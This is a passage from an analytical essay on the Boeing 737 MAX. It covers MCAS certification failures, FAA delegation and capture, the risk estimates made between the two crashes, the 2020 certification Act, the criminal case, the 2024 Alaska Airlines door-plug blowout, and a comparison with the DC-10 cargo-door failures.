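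The engineering office received information about MCAS in pieces. The panel found that Boeing's certification documents never treated the system as one complete function, and that Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments when the design changed. After expanding MCAS in 2016, the company did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. The Transportation Department inspector general's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, similarly found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

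Boeing had taken MCAS out of the draft crew manual, so the training board was not fully aware of the system and could not judge what pilots needed to learn about it. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved Level B training, which it thought pilots could finish on a computer in about two hours. Boeing had announced two years earlier that 737 pilots would not need a simulator course, while the FAA was still questioning that assumption.

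The FAA did little to bring together engineers who knew how far MCAS could now move the stabilizer and training specialists who knew that pilots would not be told about it. Together, they might have spotted the danger. The FAA also employed very few human factors specialists. Nobody singled out MCAS for extra human factors scrutiny, so nobody designed tests of how ordinary crews would cope with it.

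News reports put much of the blame on Boeing. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported the panel's finding that the company withheld key information from pilots and regulators, and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system. Christopher Hart, who chaired the panel, was more cautious in his covering letter. He asked whether people failed to see what might go wrong partly because they communicated poorly as MCAS changed from a "relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". He also wondered whether delegation had become so bureaucratic that it discouraged people from talking to each other. Boeing's plan to play down MCAS is well documented, but the FAA's divided offices would have made even an open company harder to supervise.

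### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA's Boeing office delegated a high percentage of the findings on the MAX to Boeing's own organisation under ODA. The office still had to make the remaining findings while supervising Boeing's work. The panel concluded that the office may have had too few staff to involve enough specialists in the MAX, and that some of its engineers had little experience of the technology.

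The system therefore relied heavily on the authorised representatives, the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. The House committee documented four cases where it thought representatives had failed to serve the agency's interests. One was the 2013 decision to describe MCAS as part of an existing system. In another, at least four representatives knew that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in the simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016 a representative raised concerns within Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation but did not take them to the agency.

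The remaining case involved the alert that should have warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing complained to its software supplier that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which most airlines had not bought. Boeing had approved that version of the software two years earlier. A representative agreed to postpone the fix until 2020, to coincide with the launch of a larger MAX. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later the company gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as though it worked. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work.

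The FAA later said that the MAX could have met safety regulations without this alert, but that Boeing had to make it work once it was part of the approved design. The committee acknowledged that not all of the four episodes broke FAA rules. That is itself a weakness in the delegation system, since an FAA representative could know that a test pilot had called a failure catastrophic and have no clear duty to tell the agency.

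### What the surveys show about pressure

In 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives about pressure at work. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee, whose summary omits the number of respondents.

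The survey is more credible because it was done before anyone had died on a MAX, so hindsight cannot have influenced the answers. The respondents were also telling their employer something it would not have wanted to hear. We can be less sure how well they represented their colleagues, because people with a grievance may be keener to fill in a survey and frightened people less so. But even if half of the representatives did not reply and none of those felt any pressure, about one in five overall would still have felt it.

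The survey's reports of pressure cannot show that any representative approved something he or she would otherwise have rejected. The 2016 emails about MCAS, for instance, seem to reflect mistakes about how the software behaved more than attempts to silence anyone. The fear of reporting may matter more for the safety of the system, because the FAA could learn about some problems only if representatives spoke up.

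The figures are even weaker evidence about the role of Airbus, because undue pressure might come from a manager's deadline, a budget or an impatient customer, and a representative under pressure may not know what caused it. There is plenty of evidence of schedule pressure at Boeing. The leaders of the MAX programme kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the first powering up of the aircraft's systems and to its first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called it an "excitement generator" and said one of the team's mantras was "the value of a day". In 2012, to save money, Boeing also cut 2,000 hours from the testing meant to check that changes to the aircraft's electronics had not broken anything else.

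Some of that urgency probably came from competition, since Boeing had promised aircraft to airlines that could have bought from Airbus. But large engineering projects have deadlines and budgets even without a rival. To separate the two causes, someone would have to ask the same questions of representatives on a programme with a tight schedule and no close competitor.

After the crashes, the FAA commissioned a survey of staff in its Aviation Safety Organization. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, carried it out and produced a draft report in February 2020. Of those who responded, 49 percent believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, 43 percent thought the FAA delegated too much certification work, and 34 percent gave fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report safety issues. MITRE also wrote that many employees thought senior leaders were "overly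 concerned with achieving the business-oriented outcomes" of industry.

This survey is weaker evidence about how the FAA approved the MAX. By 2020 staff had lived through a year of hearings and bad publicity, which may have changed how they saw their managers. The question about retribution was also about why employees in general stay silent, so someone could cite retribution without ever having kept quiet about a hazard. The survey does show that distrust existed at the FAA as well as at Boeing.

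### The months between the crashes

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on what pilots should do if a false angle-of-attack reading moved the stabilizer. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive ordering airlines to add the procedure to their flight manuals. Neither document mentioned MCAS. The FAA later told the House committee that it had named the system in a draft of the directive and then deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS to its MAX customers on 10 November, after airlines had started asking about it.

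A crew that knew about MCAS would have had a better chance of recognising the problem. A pilot can cut power to the stabilizer without knowing what is moving it, but the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had managed this only with a third pilot's help.

In December FAA staff formally assessed the risk and estimated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. That month Boeing told the agency that it had not repeated its failure analysis. It had never examined what would happen if one sensor was lost and the other then gave false readings, a combination it considered extremely improbable, although it had judged that a slow response by the pilots could be catastrophic. The FAA did not find that any of this broke its rules.

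The FAA allowed the MAX to keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, saying repeatedly that it lacked the data to justify grounding the plane. It did question Boeing's plans for pilot training. At the end of January, Boeing proposed that pilots should need only Level A training on MCAS, the least demanding kind. On 1 March, the FAA warned the company that the software changes might not qualify for that level. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March.

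It is unclear how far up the agency the risk estimate went. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff in December 2019 that he was not familiar with its details. He also said he could not recall talking to Boeing about the MAX between the two crashes. In emails from January 2019, a senior Boeing official asked him for a call about Lion Air, and he agreed to speak the next day. The committee could not establish whether the call took place.

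After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the United States did so on 13 March. Airliner Watch (2023) describes a later Transportation Department review of emails from those days. The FAA had received preliminary flight data on 11 March, but the data were not detailed enough to compare with the Lion Air flight. Officials were also hearing things about the aircraft's configuration that suggested MCAS might not be involved. This helps explain the delay, but it also suggests that the FAA wanted evidence of a link before it would act, while other regulators were willing to ground the aircraft before investigating.

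### What the risk estimate implied

The figure of 15 crashes can be turned into a rate with some rough assumptions about the fleet. Suppose that Boeing delivered the 3,600 or so aircraft that it had on order when the MAX was certified, and that each of them flew 3,000 hours a year for 25 years. Then:

3,600 × 3,000 × 25 = 270 million flight hours

15 ÷ 270 million ≈ 1 crash per 18 million flight hours.

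With every aircraft in service, that would mean a fatal crash about every twenty months. This rate is more than 50 times the FAA's design limit for a catastrophic failure, which is one per billion flight hours. Different assumptions about the fleet would not bring the rate within that limit, because the fleet would have to fly 15 billion hours for 15 crashes to meet it, and that would take 200,000 aircraft.

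The FAA expected Boeing to fix MCAS, so it never proposed to accept all 15 crashes. It accepted only the risk until then, while far fewer aircraft were flying. When Lion Air 610 crashed, about 200 MAXs had the faulty disagreement alert. These were more than 80 percent of the fleet, so fewer than 250 MAXs were in service. If the fleet averaged 300 aircraft over the winter, it flew about 220,000 hours between the risk assessment on 11 December and the second crash. At one crash per 18 million hours, the chance of an accident in that time was about 1 in 80. If the software fix had taken six months, the chance would have been about 1 in 40.

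The FAA's estimate of the crash risk was probably much too low. If the fleet grew steadily from zero to 250 aircraft between May 2017 and October 2018, it flew roughly 530,000 hours before the Lion Air crash. At the FAA's estimated rate, the chance of a crash in that time was only about 3 percent. The agency may have expected its November directive to make pilots better at handling the failure, but the crash was still a strong reason to doubt any estimate that made it so unlikely.

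The table compares the estimate with other rates. The worldwide figure comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which put the recent average at one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The conversion to hours assumes two hours per flight.

| Rate | Fatal crashes per 100 million flight hours |
|---|---|
| FAA limit for a single catastrophic failure condition | 0.1 |
| FAA estimate for the MAX if Boeing did not fix MCAS | about 6 |
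| Airliners worldwide, all causes | about 17 to 20 |
| The MAX from May 2017 to the second crash | about 230 |

Two crashes are too few to measure a rate precisely, but even the low end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the MAX's record is about five times the FAA's estimate. The table may also help explain why the estimate did not cause more alarm. MCAS seemed to add about a third to the usual risk of a crash from all other causes.

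### Was the FAA captured?

The House committee blamed the FAA's poor oversight on regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates at the public's expense. The committee's most direct evidence came from several career officials, who gave examples of FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. In one case, managers overruled specialists who objected to a lightning protection feature on the 787.

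The committee objected that FAA managers overruled specialists at Boeing's request, on designs that the specialists considered potentially unsafe and in breach of the rules. Overruling a specialist does not necessarily mean that a manager has been captured, since specialists can be too cautious and somebody has to make the final decision. The lightning dispute concerned a different aircraft, and it does not explain what went wrong with MCAS, because FAA specialists did not know about a version of that system and so could not object to it.

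Republicans made similar accusations. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, ordered an investigation in April 2019 that lasted twenty months. His staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place after the crashes, when the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The staff also said that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review. These findings make the charge of capture harder to dismiss as partisan, although they mostly concern what the FAA did later.

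The FAA and Boeing have both maintained that the certification complied with the regulations, and they have some independent support. The Department of Transportation OIG found that they had followed the established process, and the panel said the same about the Changed Product Rule. But the panel also recommended that the FAA check whether the MAX complied with rules on autopilot systems, the flight manual and stall tests. The aircraft that Boeing delivered with an inoperative alert also did not match their approved design.

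Even if the certification complied with the rules, that is a weak defence of the system. The committee argued that if an aircraft can meet the rules and then crash twice in five months, the rules are inadequate. Hart's letter made the milder point that meeting every regulation does not guarantee safety, because rules cannot anticipate everything that complex systems might do. But this also weakens the case that Boeing had captured the FAA, since outdated rules and a shortage of experts could have let MCAS through even if every FAA manager had been independent of Boeing.

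Those ordinary failings seem to explain most of the facts of the original approval. Capture is a more plausible explanation for the FAA's conduct after the Lion Air crash, when it had a written estimate of the danger and removed the system's name from its own directive. But the agency also issued that directive within ten days and resisted Boeing's request for minimal training, which a thoroughly captured regulator would have been less likely to do. Officials may have been reluctant to harm Boeing, the only American maker of large airliners, while it was competing with Airbus. Competition would then have reduced safety in another way, but this is conjecture. The FAA employees who complained about their leaders' concern for business were talking about industry in general.

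Defenders of delegation argue that the FAA has no realistic alternative, because the people who understand a new aircraft best work for the company that designed it. The panel largely agreed. It noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and that extensive delegation does not in itself make flying less safe if the regulator stays involved. The safety record also supports this. When the panel reported in October 2019, only one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline in more than ten years.

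A regulator needs some expertise of its own to know when it is missing something. The FAA's Boeing office did not have enough, and the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing's ODA structure did not make the company's representatives independent enough. Boeing's expertise is a good reason to let its engineers run the tests and do the calculations, but it does not justify keeping the results from the FAA. The agency would not have needed a large staff to understand the simulator test that Boeing's own pilot had judged catastrophic.

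## What changed at Boeing and its regulator after the crashes

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again twenty months later, on 18 November 2020. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding, in compensation to airlines and extra production costs, at $18.6 billion. That is more than two and a half times the roughly $7 billion Boeing stood to save by not designing a new aircraft.

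Boeing should have learned from a loss of this size that thin safety margins are expensive, and the years since 2019 are a rough test of whether it did. Boeing has paid heavily, faced a criminal charge and worked under a new certification law, while Airbus has remained its only serious rival. Yet in January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new MAX in flight.

### How far Boeing fell behind

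In 2018 the two makers delivered almost the same number of airliners. Boeing has trailed in every year since.

| Year | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 |
| 2021 | 340 | 611 |
| 2022 | 480 | 661 |
| 2023 | 528 | 735 |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 |
| 2026, to the end of October | 524 | 621 |

From 2019 onwards, Airbus delivered about 2,250 more aircraft than Boeing. Boeing also reported a net loss every year from 2019 to 2024, totaling more than $35 billion. The crashes explain only part of this. The pandemic stopped many airlines from taking new aircraft, manufacturing defects held up 787 deliveries for more than a year, and a strike closed the 737 factory for seven weeks in 2024.

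Boeing has since partly recovered. Its deliveries in the first ten months of 2026 were 6.3 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Les livraisons d'avions commerciaux de Boeing en baisse conséquente en octobre* (2026). But by early December it had said it would miss its target of 500 deliveries of the 737 for the year. Airbus also had difficulties and needed a record 160 deliveries in December to reach its target of 870, as Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026) reports.

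Airlines have kept ordering from Boeing. It won 847 net orders in the first ten months of 2025 and 851 in the same months of 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Boeing livre 524 avions commerciaux sur les dix premiers mois de 2026* (2026). Airbus won 514 in the first nine months of 2025 but 1,105 in the same period of 2026, according to CAPA's *Airbus reports 547 commercial aircraft deliveries, 1174 gross orders for 9M2026* (2026).

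An airline that had lost faith in Boeing would have to join the back of a long queue at Airbus. In autumn 2026 Airbus had 9,310 undelivered orders and Boeing had 6,979, about eleven years' work for each at current rates. A duopoly can therefore weaken the penalty for a safety failure, and it may also strengthen the temptation to cut safety margins.

### What the 2020 Act requires

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions address failures in the approval of the MAX.

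The disclosure rule covers any system that operates the controls or changes the flight path without a pilot's command. Manufacturers must give the FAA the system's design details, intended functions and failure modes, even if the agency has delegated the finding. They must also report any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any handling problem that needs software to correct. The flight manual has to describe the system and explain what pilots should do if it malfunctions. Under these rules, Boeing could not have lawfully kept MCAS out of the manual and would have struggled to justify withholding the ten-second simulator result.

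A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rule faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Boeing reportedly stood to lose the same amount per aircraft if it broke its training promise to Southwest, so the penalty alone might not deter a manufacturer.

The Act requires the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating any finding on a design feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, unless the task is routine. The MAX's approval had depended on an assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

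The FAA must also approve each employee whom a company appoints to act on the agency's behalf. The Act forbids supervisors from interfering with these representatives and protects their right to speak directly to the agency. But the manufacturer still employs and pays them.

Another provision required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding hazards, judging their severity and checking that the remedies work. The FAA did not publish its rule until April 2024 and gave Boeing three years to comply.

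### How Congress relaxed the alerting rule

The Act also barred the FAA from certifying an airliner after 27 December 2022 unless its crew-alerting system sorted messages by urgency and helped pilots to prioritise, as EICAS does on Boeing's other airliners. Boeing had expected the FAA to certify the two remaining versions of the MAX, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, before that date, but both programmes ran late.

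Boeing asked Congress for an exemption, arguing that pilots who switched between versions of the MAX would be safer if all the cockpits worked the same way. In July 2022 its chief executive, David Calhoun, said the company might cancel the MAX 10 without an exemption. Families of the crash victims opposed any change to the law.

The consistency argument has some merit, since a pilot who flies two versions in one week could confuse their alerts. But it would justify keeping an old cockpit as long as any aircraft with it remained in service. Boeing also had a commercial reason to want the exemption. It had introduced the MAX 10 in 2017 to compete with Airbus, as KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) notes, and a new alerting system would have meant more delay and pilot training.

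In December 2022 Congress exempted aircraft whose makers had applied for approval before the Act became law. In return, it required two smaller improvements across the MAX fleet: an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which checks the two vanes against a value calculated from other data, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The deadlines ran from the certification of the MAX 10, so any delay in certifying it gave Boeing more time.

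The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, after nearly 1,000 test flights. As a result, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, newly certificated 737s need the improvements from October 2027, and existing MAXs need them by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) calls the MAX 10 the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 Act. That is true of the Act as amended, but Congress had by then removed the alerting rule for this aircraft. The rest of the law still required more documentation of safety assessments and a fuller evaluation of human factors, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). Boeing had 1,555 orders for the MAX 10 when the FAA approved it, yet the agency had made the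 company wait for years.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Prosecutors said that two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS while the agency was deciding how much training pilots would need. The department signed a deferred prosecution agreement with Boeing, under which it would later drop the charge if the company kept its promises.

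Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and a $243.6 million fine. A Texas jury acquitted Mark Forkner, one of the two Boeing pilots, of related charges in March 2022.

Boeing's three-year term under the agreement was due to end on 7 January 2024. The panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines MAX two days earlier, as the families' lawyer Paul Cassell points out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed that summer to plead guilty, but in December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because of how the government would choose an independent monitor.

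In May 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and asked the court to dismiss the charge. Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million fine, add $444.5 million to a fund for the victims' families and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. Judge Reed O'Connor granted the dismissal in November because he believed he had no power to refuse it. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

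Prosecutors defended the deal by arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing. WTOP's *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) also reports Boeing's statement that more than 60 families supported the deal. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Boeing therefore has no criminal conviction over the MAX, and no jury has weighed the evidence against the company.

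The two fines total $487 million, less than 3 percent of what Boeing said the grounding had cost it. The fines were unlikely to make Boeing careful if the much larger cost of the MAX disaster had not. A conviction might have had more effect, since it could have put the company's government contracts at risk and brought in an outside monitor.

Shareholders suing Boeing have also had a setback. In July 2026 a federal appeals court withdrew class-action status from their suit, which accuses Boeing of putting profit before safety in the years before the Alaska Airlines accident, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). The ruling makes the suit harder to pursue but does not settle whether the accusation is true.

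### The missing bolts

The MAX 9 has an opening on each side of the cabin for an extra emergency exit, which airlines need only if they fit many seats. On planes with fewer seats, a panel called a mid exit door plug fills the opening. Twelve fittings on the plug press against matching stops on the fuselage, so air pressure cannot push the plug out unless it first slides upwards. Four bolts keep it from sliding up.

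On 5 January 2024 the left door plug came off Alaska Airlines flight 1282 as it climbed through 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely, but seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. Boeing had delivered the aircraft less than ten weeks earlier, and it had made 154 flights.

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) gives the fullest account. The supplier Spirit AeroSystems delivered the fuselage to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with the plug bolted in place. On 1 September 2023 Boeing workers recorded five faulty rivets beside it. Five days later a Spirit contractor reported that he had replaced them, but Boeing's inspectors noted that the rivets were "just painted over". Spirit later explained that the contractor had confused the aircraft with another.

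The repair was still unfinished as the aircraft moved down the production line, and staff twice referred it to more senior managers. To reach the rivets, workers had to remove the bolts and open the plug. Boeing's procedure required a removal record for this, listing the steps for restoring the part and calling for a final quality inspection. A 17 September entry in the company's tracking system included a reminder to write the record before opening the plug.

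Someone opened the plug the next morning without creating a removal record. The only member of the door team with real experience was on leave. On the evening of 19 September, somebody closed the plug when nobody from the door team was on duty. A photograph taken soon afterwards shows no bolts in the three visible positions. The following day, an inspector approved the rivet repair from its paperwork, without looking at the aircraft. She had no record that anyone had opened the plug.

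Over the next few months, the plug crept upwards by fractions of an inch until it came free. Investigators never established who had opened or closed it. Everyone they asked denied knowing, and Boeing kept factory video for only 30 days.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workforce adequate training, guidance and oversight, and did not blame the unknown workers. The instruction on removing parts was more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than directions. Boeing had revised it 11 times in ten years, usually adding more detail when people failed to follow it. New members of the door team learned by watching colleagues, and Boeing kept no list of the tasks they had mastered.

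The FAA had known of problems with Boeing's instruction on removals. Between 2018 and 2023 the agency dealt with 16 compliance cases involving the instruction, seven of which its own inspectors had raised. Each time it accepted Boeing's remedy, and the problem came back. The FAA had five inspectors assigned to 737 production when the aircraft was in the factory. Their audits at Renton produced 68 alleged breaches in the year to September 2023, but none cited the instruction. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA" (NTSB, *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025).

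The accident provides only limited evidence about whether the 2020 Act works. Most of the law concerns how the FAA approves designs, and the plug's design was sound. The plug failed because bolts were missing. The law's requirement for a safety management system was more relevant, but it was not yet in force. Boeing had set up a voluntary system in 2021, but it had not fully reached the 737 production line. Investigators asked 15 production workers and managers about it, and none could explain what a safety management system was.

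### What outside experts found, and how the FAA responded

The 2020 Act also required an outside review of safety culture at companies with ODA authority to make findings for the FAA. The agency convened a panel of 24 experts, who began work in early 2023 and reported in February 2024. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, examined seven surveys and interviewed over 250 employees at six sites. It did not investigate particular accidents, and it had finished most of its work before the door plug failed.

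The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety. Boeing had adopted the right safety terms, but its procedures were complicated and kept changing, and many employees did not understand their role in them. Boeing had reorganised the management of the representatives who act for the FAA, which made interference less likely, but managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings. The panel also wanted pilots and human factors specialists to have more influence over design.

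These findings describe Boeing almost five years after the second crash. They cannot show whether its culture was even worse in 2016, but they make it hard to believe that the crashes had transformed the company.

The FAA responded more forcefully to the door plug failure than to the Lion Air crash. It grounded the affected aircraft the next day. Every bolt was in place on the 169 other aircraft inspected, all but one of those covered by the order, so the missing bolts were probably not a common fault. The FAA also sent more inspectors to the factories and capped 737 production at 38 a month until Boeing satisfied the agency about quality, which removed the reward for hurrying.

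The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025. *Boeing поставил в октябре 49 самолетов и получил 165 заказов* (2026) reports that Boeing announced a further increase to 47 in June 2026, and that the MAX 7 won approval earlier that year. Boeing expects to deliver the first MAX 7s and MAX 10s in 2027. It plans to reach 52 a month, roughly its rate before the crashes, in the second half of that year. A shortage of wings now limits production more than the regulator does.

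The FAA has also handed back some of Boeing's delegated powers. It took over final approval of each finished MAX in 2019 and each finished 787 in 2022. Since September 2025, FAA and Boeing inspectors have handled these approvals in alternate weeks, as The Independent's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reports. The agency said the arrangement would free its staff to inspect the production line.

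In the same month, the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorised representative to approve a MAX that did not meet required standards, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The proposed fine is about a quarter of Boeing's profit on a single MAX, based on Moody's estimate of that profit.

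### Rivalry, schedules or lost experience

People often cite the door plug failure as more evidence that competition with Airbus makes Boeing careless. Boeing had reason to hurry in 2023, because it had delivered 181 fewer aircraft than Airbus the year before and was trying to return to its old production rate. The alleged pressure on the representative is also direct evidence that Boeing could put deliveries before safety.

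But Boeing would have had reason to hurry even without a rival. Airlines pay much of an aircraft's price on delivery, and after four years of losses Boeing needed the money. It had more than 5,600 undelivered orders at the end of 2023, so it was in less immediate danger of losing sales to Airbus than in 2011, when American Airlines was about to place its order.

The interviews only modestly support the idea that workers were rushing. Several people on the production line mentioned pressure, but most did not consider it undue, and none said that anyone had pushed them into work beyond their abilities. They may have been guarded, since Boeing was looking for the people who had opened the plug and one team leader felt he was facing reprisals. Nobody knows why the person who opened the plug did not write a removal record. It could have been haste, ignorance or a misreading of the 50-page instruction.

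Boeing's 737 workforce became less experienced after the crashes. The company cut production and stopped hiring, and many of its older workers left during the pandemic. It began hiring quickly in 2022, and many of the new workers had never worked in manufacturing. A Boeing executive told investigators that about half of the 737 workforce used to have more than ten years' experience, compared with 25 to 30 percent after the 2024 door-plug accident. Four of the five door-team members the NTSB interviewed had worked on 737 doors for less than two years. Boeing's head of quality did not know of any formal assessment of the risks of losing so much experience.

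The grounding that followed one safety failure at Boeing may therefore have helped cause the next. Something similar could happen again. Boeing intends to cut about 2,500 jobs, or 5 percent of its airliner division, because production has risen more slowly than planned. The effect on safety will depend on who leaves and whether Boeing has to replace them quickly.

Inexperience cannot be the whole explanation, because people had been breaking the rules on removals for at least ten years. Experienced mechanics may have made up for a bad procedure by knowing which steps mattered. If so, their knowledge was part of Boeing's safety margin, though no failure analysis included it.

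We cannot separate these causes using Boeing's history alone. Boeing has competed with Airbus throughout the period, so we can't compare these years with years when it had no rival. It also lost skilled workers at almost the same time as it pushed for higher production, and each made the other more dangerous. The pandemic and many decisions by Boeing's managers came between the A320neo and the loss of skills, even if one can trace that loss back through the grounding and the MAX to the A320neo. If we accepted a chain of causes that long, we could blame Airbus for almost anything Boeing did after 2011.

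Half of Boeing's 16 compliance cases on removals came from the 737 line, although 737s made up about two-thirds of its deliveries in those years. If competition with the A320neo had been the main cause, the 737 line should have had more than its share. But this is weak evidence, since there were very few cases and nine of them came to light because Boeing reported them itself.

Airbus is a more useful comparison because it was competing directly with Boeing. In December 2025, it cut its delivery target for the year by 4 percent, to 790, because of a production quality problem, according to Reuters' *Boeing deliveries fall 17% in November, trail Airbus* (2025). Airbus was well ahead of Boeing at the time, and a short delay posed little risk to it.

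## The DC-10, the TriStar and a cargo door

McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed offer another comparison between direct rivals, because around 1970 they were building almost the same airliner for the same customers. McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 and Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar were both wide-bodies with an engine under each wing and a third at the tail.

The DC-10 outsold the TriStar. But on 3 March 1974 one lost a cargo door soon after leaving Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people aboard. It was the worst air disaster up to that time. A door on another DC-10 had failed in the same way less than two years earlier.

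### Two aircraft for one market

Both designs grew out of a 1966 request from American Airlines for a wide-body smaller than Boeing's 747. In February 1968 American chose the DC-10. People expected that choice to be a "knockout blow" to the TriStar, according to the Plane Tales podcast episode *The Applegate Memorandum* (2023). But TWA and Eastern ordered the TriStar within weeks, and United then chose the DC-10, so both companies had enough orders to go ahead.

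The FAA recalls a widespread belief that the market would not support three wide-bodies, and that a manufacturer could dominate it only if its aircraft had no problems that might put off buyers. The 747 was already established, so the loser would probably be Lockheed's TriStar or McDonnell Douglas's DC-10.

The learning curve shows why the market was too small. McDonnell Douglas built 446 DC-10s, including 60 tankers for the US Air Force, and Lockheed built 250 TriStars. On the 20 percent curve, a single maker of all 696 would have needed about 28 percent less labour for its last aircraft than Lockheed needed for its last TriStar.

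McDonnell Douglas also reached the market first. The DC-10 entered service in August 1971 and the TriStar in April 1972. Lockheed had designed the TriStar around a new Rolls-Royce engine, and in February 1971 the cost of developing it bankrupted Rolls-Royce. The British government rescued the engine business, and Congress guaranteed $250 million in loans to keep Lockheed going. The DC-10 used General Electric engines, so it avoided the resulting delay.

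Lockheed lost heavily on the TriStar, and most historians of the contest think that McDonnell Douglas lost money on the DC-10 too.

### How an unlocked door could look locked

Most airliner passenger doors work like a bath plug, so the pressure inside the cabin holds them shut. The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards, which left more room in the hold but meant that the pressure pushed them outwards. At 11,000 feet, with the cabin still close to sea-level pressure, the pressure difference is about 5 pounds per square inch. The rear cargo door had an area of about 20 square feet, so the force on it was more than 14,000 pounds, or about six and a half tonnes.

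Closing the door safely took four steps:

1. An electric motor drove a set of hooks, the latches, around rollers on the door sill.
2. The latches turned past their centre point, after which pressure on the door could not push them back.
3. A worker pulled down a handle on the outside, which slid a locking pin behind each latch and closed a small vent door.
4. A switch detected the movement of the locking mechanism and turned off a warning light in the cockpit.

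If the latches stopped short in the second step, the pins would hit them and the handle should not move. The vent door would then stay open and keep the aircraft from pressurising. But the parts between the handle and the pins could bend. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, near Windsor* (1973) describes a test in which about 120 pounds of force moved the handle to its locked position without engaging the pins. The bending could also turn off the warning light, because its switch needed less than an eighth of an inch of movement.

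The handle, the vent door and the light therefore looked like three separate checks, but the same bent mechanism could defeat them all.

As the aircraft climbed, the pressure pushed the half-closed latches back against the motor. Two bolts held the motor's mounting to the door. The manufacturer estimated that in the 1972 Windsor accident, a pressure difference of about 4.5 pounds per square inch would have been enough to break them. This helps explain why both doors failed at nearly the same altitude.

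McDonnell Douglas found that even when the vent door stayed open, a nylon baggage curtain could cover the opening and let the aircraft hold a pressure difference of about 5 pounds per square inch, more than the bolts could withstand.

Losing a cargo door could be fatal because it could make the cabin floor collapse. The floor separated two pressurised spaces, so it normally had to carry only people, seats and equipment. When the hold suddenly lost its air, the air in the cabin pressed down on the floor, and the vents between the cabin and the hold were too small to let it through in time. A pressure difference of 5 pounds per square inch puts about three and a half tonnes on every square metre, roughly the weight of forty people. The cables that controlled the tail and the rear engine ran through the floor beams, so a collapse could disable those controls.

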